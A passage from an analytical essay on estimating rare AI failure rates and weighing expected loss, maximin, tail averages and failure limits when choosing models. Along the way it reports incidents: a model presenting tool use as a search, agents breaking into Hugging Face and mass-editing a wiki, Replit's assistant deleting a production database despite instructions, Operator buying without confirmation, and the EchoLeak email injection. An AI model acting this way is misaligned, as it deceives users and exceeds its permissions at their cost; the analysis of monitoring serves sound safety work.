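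Failures that matter only in a small share of conversations are easy to miss. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts, which would be 1.25 million of 2.5 billion messages a day. If ChatGPT replied dangerously to one in a thousand of those, it would give 1,250 dangerous replies a day, but only one for every two million messages overall. The replay method could not measure a rate that low in general traffic. By the rule of three, a test made up only of messages with signs of suicidal thoughts could rule out a failure rate of one in a thousand, with 95% confidence, after about 3,000 replies with no failures.

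A company with enough traffic will eventually encounter failures that never appeared in its tests, but it still has to distinguish them from false alarms. If one conversation in a million contained a failure, a monitor that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless conversations would raise about 100 false alarms for every real failure.

### Rates that companies have measured in real use

The most useful company data compare predictions with real traffic. OpenAI's replay study found one new kind of misbehaviour in the releases it covered. GPT-5.1 sometimes used a web browsing tool as a calculator and presented this to the user as a search. This was the most frequent misaligned behaviour the study tracked. OpenAI says replaying conversations would have revealed it before release, but it reached that conclusion in retrospect. The behaviour is also more dishonest than dangerous, so predicting it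 is only weak evidence that the method can predict a catastrophe.

In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried the same approach with about 100,000 WildChat conversations. They compared 19 kinds of failure across five OpenAI models, with rates that differed by up to four orders of magnitude. The predictions for three recent models were typically within a factor of about three of the rates in real use. But for the six kinds of failure most relevant to agents, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the others. WildChat consists mostly of short chats from 2023 and 2024, and agents now work in very different conditions.

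The 19 categories include self-harm, violence, invented facts and false claims about completed work, but none covers endless loops, garbled text or other disordered output. The results therefore don't show how often these models produce such output. A category's rate also doesn't show how severe its worst cases were.

Over five months, OpenAI monitored tens of millions of runs of the coding agents its own staff use, according to IT Brief UK. About 1,000 runs triggered alerts of moderate severity, many because staff were deliberately testing the system, and no real conversation triggered the highest level. With at least 20 million runs, the rate of moderate alerts was at most about one in 20,000. If the monitor missed nothing and the runs were independent, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about one in seven million on the rate of the most severe failures.

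OpenAI published those figures in March 2026, and the agents broke into Hugging Face four months later. Both facts can be true because the break-in involved evaluation runs, a newer model and weaker safeguards, while the clean record was evidence only about the kind of work it covered. The company says its monitor caught everything employees had reported separately, but failures that both missed would not show up in that comparison, so their number is unknown.

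OpenAI also looks for failures that nobody has thought to define. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, had AI judges examine conversations in which the user's mood got worse. These were about twice as likely as others to contain a breach of the company's rules for its models. In one, a user made an ambiguous request for a spreadsheet macro, and ChatGPT wrote one that deleted all the user's data. A collapse would probably upset users too, so the same search might find it, but the search would not work for an agent that runs with nobody watching.

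### Missing denominators and selective reports

An incident report shows that a failure can happen, but estimating its rate also requires the number of comparable uses, which is usually missing. The reports of Gemini's loops, for example, omit the number of coding sessions that ended normally.

Comparing companies by their incident counts is risky because a company that publishes more detail will supply more of the incidents. METR's list, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, includes 24 from public documents, of which 21 come from Anthropic's reports on its own models and three from an OpenAI blog post. These counts don't show that Anthropic's agents misbehave seven times as often. METR adds that many public accounts contain too little information to grade or interpret easily.

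Companies also choose what to disclose. In another 2026 incident, OpenAI's agents reportedly made more than 15,000 edits to a German coding wiki. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes the company as saying it had not disclosed this because it was similar to incidents it had already shared. Leaving out repeats means the public record can't be used to count failures, though it may be reasonable when the aim is to illustrate kinds of failure. Fortune (2026) quotes Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, who says the US transparency laws passed so far would not cover such events.

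Delays in discovering incidents also distort the record. The four incidents OpenAI disclosed in mid-October had all happened in June, but it learned of three of them only in August or September. A recent month with few reported incidents may be one that nobody has finished investigating. Users probably distort the record in a different way, by sharing entertaining failures, such as a chatbot insulting itself 86 times, more often than failures where the chatbot quietly gives up.

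Even an accurate failure rate can soon go out of date. Google was already changing Gemini while users were posting examples of its loops, and OpenAI's reported improvement of 65% to 80% came within about two months. OpenAI also warns that changes in its definitions and methods may make later measurements hard to compare with earlier ones.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends standard contents for incident reports and lists records that developers should keep for investigators. According to The Decoder, METR similarly proposes that companies log incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the findings. Estimating incident rates would also require the log to include the number of similar runs that went normally and the versions of the model and safeguards in use.

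Even with good access, failures can be hard to investigate. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face incident, many of them extremely long, and relied heavily on often unreliable AI agents to analyse them. Much of their evidence about motives came from the written reasoning of the agents under investigation. OpenAI has since found that the reasoning of its newer model Astra reveals substantially less about possible misbehaviour. That will make coherent misconduct harder to investigate, but an endless loop would still be obvious from the output.

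## Should the worst cases decide?

A company choosing a model may have to weigh frequent small failures against rare severe ones. Suppose Model A loses 1 point in 4% of uses, while Model B loses 1 point in 1% of uses and 100 points in 0.01%. Which model is better depends on the rule for combining these losses.

| Rule | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 0.04 | 0.02 | B |
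| Average of the worst 5% | 0.8 | 0.4 | B |
| Average of the worst 0.1% | 1 | 10.9 | A |
| Worst case | 1 | 100 | A |
| At most one severe failure in 20,000 uses, then expected loss | Meets the limit | Exceeds the limit | A |
| At most one severe failure in 5,000 uses, then expected loss | Meets the limit, 0.04 | Meets the limit, 0.02 | B |

B's expected loss is 0.01 × 1 + 0.0001 × 100 = 0.02, and half of it comes from the one use in 10,000 that loses 100 points. In the worst 0.1% of B's uses, a tenth lose 100 points and the rest lose 1, so the average loss is 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 1 = 10.9.

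In a million uses, A causes 40,000 minor failures, while B causes 10,000 minor failures and 100 severe ones. Choosing A avoids the 100 severe failures but adds 30,000 minor ones, or 300 for each severe failure avoided. A therefore has the lower expected loss only if a severe failure is more than 300 times as bad as a minor one. If each severe failure in B counts as a loss of 1,000 points instead of 100, B's expected loss rises to 0.11, and A is better by every rule in the table.

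### Expected loss against maximin

Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, argued against maximin, the rule of picking the option whose worst outcome is least bad. He held that a rational person weighs every outcome by its probability and picks the option with the best expected value.

He imagined someone in New York with two job offers, a dull and badly paid one in the city and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight. The worst outcome of taking the Chicago job is dying in a plane crash, so maximin requires taking the dull job, however small the chance of a crash. Anyone who followed the rule could never cross a street. Maximin would also favor A over B even if A lost a point on every use and B lost its 100 points once in a trillion uses.

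Maximin makes more sense when nobody knows the probabilities. *The Harsanyi-Rawls Debate* (2021) lists it among four criteria for such decisions. The philosopher John Rawls, whom Harsanyi was answering, used it in a thought experiment in which people choose their society's rules without knowing their own place in it. They cannot estimate their chances, and they would not risk a basic standard of living for the prospect of something better.

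Harsanyi replied that nobody can avoid probabilities, because every choice implies some. If someone is offered a free $100 bet for or against an election candidate, the side they choose shows whether they think the candidate's chance of winning is above or below one half. A person who follows maximin acts as though the worst outcome were almost certain, and Harsanyi saw no justification for that.

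Even without such extreme pessimism, a buyer minimising expected loss would choose A over B if they thought B's severe failures occurred in more than 0.03% of uses, three times the true rate. If B has had 1,000 runs without a severe failure, its rate could still be as high as 0.3% by the rule of three, so this suspicion would be reasonable. But if A has also had only 1,000 clean runs, the same suspicion applies to A. A lack of evidence is a reason to avoid a model only if there is less evidence about it than about the alternative.

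### When the same people bear the losses

Part of the dispute concerns fairness. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) insisted that maximin as a standard of fairness and maximin as a rule for choices under uncertainty are "two very different things". The fairness standard judges a society by how its worst-off members live. In *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, Moehler (2018) also traces the disagreement to different moral ideals rather than to a technical mistake about decision theory.

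The fairness standard is relevant to AI if severe failures always affect the same people. Suppose everyone uses B equally often, and all its severe failures fall on one user in 1,000. Those users lose 100 points in a tenth of their uses, so their expected loss is at least 10 points per use. The average loss over all users is still 0.02 points per use. The affected users could reasonably object to B even though it is better for users as a whole.

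Harsanyi thought the fairness standard also went too far. If two patients have pneumonia and there is only enough antibiotic for one, the standard would require giving it to a patient with terminal cancer, who might live a few more months, rather than to one who would recover fully. *Rawls versus utilitarianism in the light of political liberalism* finds the argument for maximin uncompelling but adds that adding up everyone's welfare is only one of many possible formulas. A developer could, for example, give extra weight to losses among the worst-served users without ignoring everyone else.

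### What expected loss requires

To calculate expected loss, someone has to assign a number to severity. Rabanser and colleagues weight a high-severity violation four times as heavily as a low-severity one. With those weights, B has the lower expected loss, because A's is lower only if a severe failure counts for more than 300 minor ones. The choice of scale can therefore determine which model comes out ahead before anyone runs a test. A company that can't agree on a scale can still calculate the break-even ratio and ask whether a severe failure is worse than that many minor ones.

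The failure rate is also hard to measure. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, warn that the severity of agent failures is often heavy-tailed, with many harmless failures and a few catastrophic ones. A test of 1,000 runs would probably miss B's severe failures, giving an estimated expected loss of about 0.01, half the true value. A single severe failure in the test would raise the estimate to about 0.11, more than five times the true value.

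### Problems with the worst case

The worst observed loss can only stay the same or grow as testing continues. Suppose two companies test identical copies of B, one with 1,000 runs and the other with 100,000. The first company will probably report a worst loss of 1 point, and the second will almost certainly report 100. Anyone who compared the reports by worst case would choose the less tested copy, which would give developers a reason to stop testing early.

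Estimating the rate of severe failures can reverse this result. A simple method, which goes back to Laplace, treats every possible failure rate as equally likely before the test. The estimate is then

(failures + 1) / (runs + 2)

With no severe failures in 1,000 runs, the estimated rate is 0.1%. With ten in 100,000, it is 0.011%. The second copy looks safer because the first hasn't had enough tests to rule out a much higher rate. The formula assumes that all failure rates are equally plausible before testing, which is debatable, since few people would consider a rate of 90% as plausible as one near 0.01%. A more optimistic assumption would still give some credit for extra testing.

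Different language models often have the same worst possible output, so it can't be used to compare them. A model that samples its words at random usually gives every token some probability, however small, unless the developer cuts off the unlikely ones. Without that cutoff, it could in principle produce any text, including the most harmful text anyone could write. For an agent, the worst possible outcome depends largely on what its tools and permissions allow.

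### The tail average as a compromise

The tail average, the mean loss over a fixed worst fraction of uses, takes account of both probability and severity. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties for measures of financial risk and called a measure with all four "coherent". Applied to losses, they are:

- If one option never loses more than another in any situation, its risk is no higher.
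- Adding a fixed loss to every outcome raises the risk by that amount.
- Doubling every loss doubles the risk.
- The risk of two things together is no more than the sum of their separate risks.

Quantiles can violate the last of these. Model A fails in 4% of uses, so the 95% quantile of its loss is 0. If a task uses A twice and the failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.96² = 7.8%. The 95% quantile of the total loss is then 1, even though it is 0 for each use alone.

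Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002) show in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* that the tail average is coherent even for losses estimated from a finite sample. But expected loss and the worst case are coherent too, so the four properties of coherence rule out quantiles but don't determine which of the other three measures to use.

Artzner and colleagues also showed that every coherent measure is the highest expected loss over some set of possible probabilities. The three rules differ only in which probabilities they allow. Expected loss uses only the estimated ones. The worst case allows any probabilities, as in Harsanyi's criticism of maximin. The average of the worst 5% allows each outcome to be up to 20 times as likely as estimated. For B, multiplying both failure rates by 20 gives 0.2 × 1 + 0.002 × 100 = 0.4, the figure in the table.

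This suggests a way to choose the fraction. A tester who thinks the true rate of severe failures could be 20 times the estimate can use the worst 5%, and one who thinks it could be 1,000 times the estimate can use the worst 0.1%. This method doesn't help with a failure that never appeared in the test, because its estimated rate is zero and any multiple of zero is zero.

Without such a reason, the fraction is arbitrary, and it can decide the result. A and B tie at the worst 2%, where both average 1 point, but any smaller fraction favours A and any larger one B. Small fractions also need large tests. The worst 5% of SHARP's 901 prompts is about 45 prompts, but the worst 0.1% would be less than one.

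A developer can also try to reduce the tail average directly. Rockafellar and Uryasev, in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, give a method that avoids sorting the losses first. For a worst fraction a,

tail average = smallest value of t + (average loss in excess of t) / a

where t can be any number and uses that lose less than t count as having no excess. For B and the worst 0.1%, the best t is 1. One use in 10,000 then exceeds it by 99 points, so the tail average is 1 + 0.0099 / 0.001 = 10.9. Because t is just another number to adjust, an optimisation program can search for the best t and the best settings together.

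### Setting a limit first

A company can also set a limit on severe failures and compare averages only among the models that meet it. Krokhmal, Uryasev and Palmquist apply this approach to investments in *Portfolio optimization with conditional value-at-risk objective and constraints*, maximising expected return while keeping the tail average below a ceiling. Their method allows several ceilings at once, each for a different fraction of the worst cases, so the decision depends less on any one of them.

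Abhishek and colleagues propose a similar rule for language models, in which a company rejects any model whose worst-5% average exceeds the company's tolerance. Rabanser and colleagues treat their safety measures as "hard constraints" and suggest that organisations require minimum levels of consistency and safety before moving an agent from trial to production.

It is hard to prove that a model meets a strict limit. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this through testing alone would take three billion hours without a catastrophe, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft. Aviation therefore has to rely heavily on analysing how each part can fail, which nobody can yet do as thoroughly for a large language model.

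Even with a much looser limit, a test can reject a model that meets it. Suppose the limit is one severe failure in 5,000 uses, and a company requires 15,000 runs without a severe failure for 95% confidence. B's true rate is half the limit, but B has only a 22% chance of passing. A test of 60,000 runs that permits up to six severe failures gives the same confidence and would pass B about 61% of the time.

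A limit also makes small differences decisive. In SHARP, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's worst-5% average of 3.78 would pass a tolerance of 3.8, while Gemini 2.5 Pro (3.87) and Qwen3-235B (3.90) would fail. Differences this small are probably noise. Abhishek and colleagues recommend grouping models into risk tiers when their intervals overlap, but a fixed tolerance can still pass some models in a tier and fail others.

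The choice of rule would have made little difference in SHARP, because the rankings by mean and by tail average are almost identical. The choice matters more when a model, like B, has a good average and an unusually severe tail.

### Judging the whole system

Companies deploy models along with other software, permissions and people. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that trustworthiness has to be assessed for this whole system. The survey covers safeguards such as permission checks, sandboxes (isolated environments that keep mistakes away from real data), human approval and rollback (restoring an earlier state). An agent that tries to delete a database does no damage if it lacks permission, and much less damage if a backup can restore the data.

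Suppose a backup reduces B's loss from 100 points to 1 in nine out of ten severe failures. B's expected loss falls from 0.02 to 0.011, and the average of its worst 0.1% falls from 10.9 to 2.0. The worst case is still 100, because the backup can fail. Denying the agent permission to delete the database would lower the worst case as well as both averages, provided the agent couldn't get around the restriction.

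Human review can have a similar effect. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant if someone checks its work, but unacceptable if it acts alone. They attribute the wide adoption of coding assistants partly to such checking.

These arguments are weaker if the safeguards tend to fail in the same cases as the model. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together, and warn against multiplying their failure rates. Suppose an agent makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 tasks, and a second model that checks its work misses one mistake in 100. If the failures were independent, a dangerous mistake would get through once in 100,000 tasks. If the checker tends to make the same errors as the agent and misses half of those mistakes, one would get through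 once in 2,000 tasks, 50 times as often.

People can miss these mistakes as well. Schneier and Sanders (2025) say in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* that language models make errors at seemingly random times and state them with full confidence, so checks designed for human errors may not catch them. Kim and colleagues traced most failures on some mathematics problems to particular numbers, so the errors are less random than they seem, but few reviewers would guess which numbers to check. Severe failures may also be too rare to keep a reviewer alert. Someone who checked 100 of B's outputs a day would see one about every 100 days.

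Rabanser and colleagues mention that Replit's AI assistant deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it, and that OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation. An instruction works as a safeguard only if the model follows it, so Pan and colleagues recommend that every consequential action pass through a separate check that the agent can't disable. They compare an agent to a junior operator who needs detailed instructions, but would give it only as much access as an untrusted account.

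Rollback doesn't work for every kind of harm. Qi and colleagues describe EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could let a specially written email expose sensitive data without the user clicking on anything. Rollback can't make a recipient forget leaked data, and a confirmation step doesn't help if the agent never triggers it. Qi and colleagues also note that safeguards can make a system more expensive or less useful.

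A tester can measure how well safeguards work without waiting for the model to fail, for example by inserting 1,000 destructive commands into an agent's runs and counting how many the safeguards block. Pan and colleagues recommend testing with deliberate faults and using measures such as the share of unsafe actions stopped before they affect anything outside the system and the time it takes to detect and contain a failure. The results will be too optimistic if real failures interfere with the safeguards in ways the artificial ones don't.

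### A companion and a drafting tool

A companion for distressed users has few of these protections. A bad reply can hurt the user as soon as they read it, and nobody can undo that. Usually no human reviews the reply first, and restricting the model's access to tools doesn't change what it can say. The company can have another model screen the replies, or transfer the conversation to a person when it deteriorates, but the screening model may misread the same conversations that the companion does.

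A reply that contributes to someone's death is far more than 300 times as bad as an awkward one, so expected loss favours A here. A limit on severe failures is probably the most practical rule, because people only have to agree on which failures are severe, not on exactly how severe they are. The company can then choose whichever model within the limit helps users most on average.

The limit would have to be strict, because even a low failure rate would harm many users of a popular service. Ruling out a rate above one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 conversations without a failure. A company could start with a small group of users under human supervision and expand only as the evidence accumulates.

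Rejecting every model also does harm. Maximin would rule out any companion that could conceivably say something terrible, even if it helped thousands of people who would otherwise have no support. The fair comparison is with the help those users would actually get without it.

For a drafting tool, average performance matters more. The writer reads each draft before using it, so an endless loop or a page of garbled text wastes perhaps a minute, while an awkward sentence takes several seconds to fix. That ratio is far below 300, so B is the better choice.

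This reasoning works for collapses because they are obvious to the writer, but a well-written fabrication is harder to spot. Pan and colleagues cite a report Deloitte Australia prepared for the government, which contained references to nonexistent works and an invented court quotation, apparently generated by AI. A company selling a legal drafting tool could therefore use expected loss for collapses but set a limit on invented sources and check citations automatically. If the tool later sends documents without the writer's review, even a garbled draft could do serious damage.

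### What a test report should publish

These two products need different rules, so a single score can't serve both. If a report gives the number of failures at each level of severity, readers can apply their own rule. The table shows what a test of 100,000 independent runs might find for each model.

| Result | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Minor failures | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% interval for the minor failure rate | 3.9% to 4.1% | 0.94% to 1.06% |
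| Severe failures | 0 | 10 |
| 95% interval for the severe failure rate | 0 to 0.004% | 0.005% to 0.018% |

Someone who thinks a severe failure should count for 1,000 points can recalculate the expected losses from this table. That would be impossible if the report gave only 0.04 and 0.02.

The report should also include the result of every run on every case, with each case run repeatedly, so that readers can see whether failures cluster on particular inputs or users. Rabanser and colleagues run each task five times, enough to reveal large inconsistencies but often too few to catch a rare collapse. If a model collapses in 10% of its runs on one case, there is only a 41% chance that five runs will include a collapse. Rabanser and colleagues also set the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it picks words, to zero where they can, but a tester who wants to estimate failures in use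 should choose the settings that users will have.

Repeated runs also allow an "all-of-k" score, which Pan and colleagues recommend. This is the share of cases on which all k runs succeed. The brittle and erratic agents in the earlier ten-case example both fail 10% of the time, but over five runs the brittle agent would score 90% and the erratic one 0.9⁵ ≈ 59%.

Reports of failures need to state how much the system was used and whether the failures clustered in time. Pan and colleagues illustrate this with records of how often self-driving cars left autonomous mode during tests in California from 2017 to 2019. The companies ranked differently by total events than by events per mile. Waymo's rate seemed to fall by about 2% a month, with a standard error of 1.1 percentage points. But its events varied about twice as much as independent events would. Accounting for this raised the standard error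 to 1.6 points, and the data no longer showed a clear improvement. Clustering would widen the intervals for A and B in the same way.

Pan and colleagues add that changes to a model, its data or its tools can make earlier evidence obsolete, so every result needs a record of the exact versions tested. The report should also state how many planned runs never finished.

Finally, testers should publish the full transcripts of the most severe runs, with private details removed. With a transcript of Qwen3-235B's divergent dialogue, readers of the Echo-N1 report could have checked whether it was a collapse.
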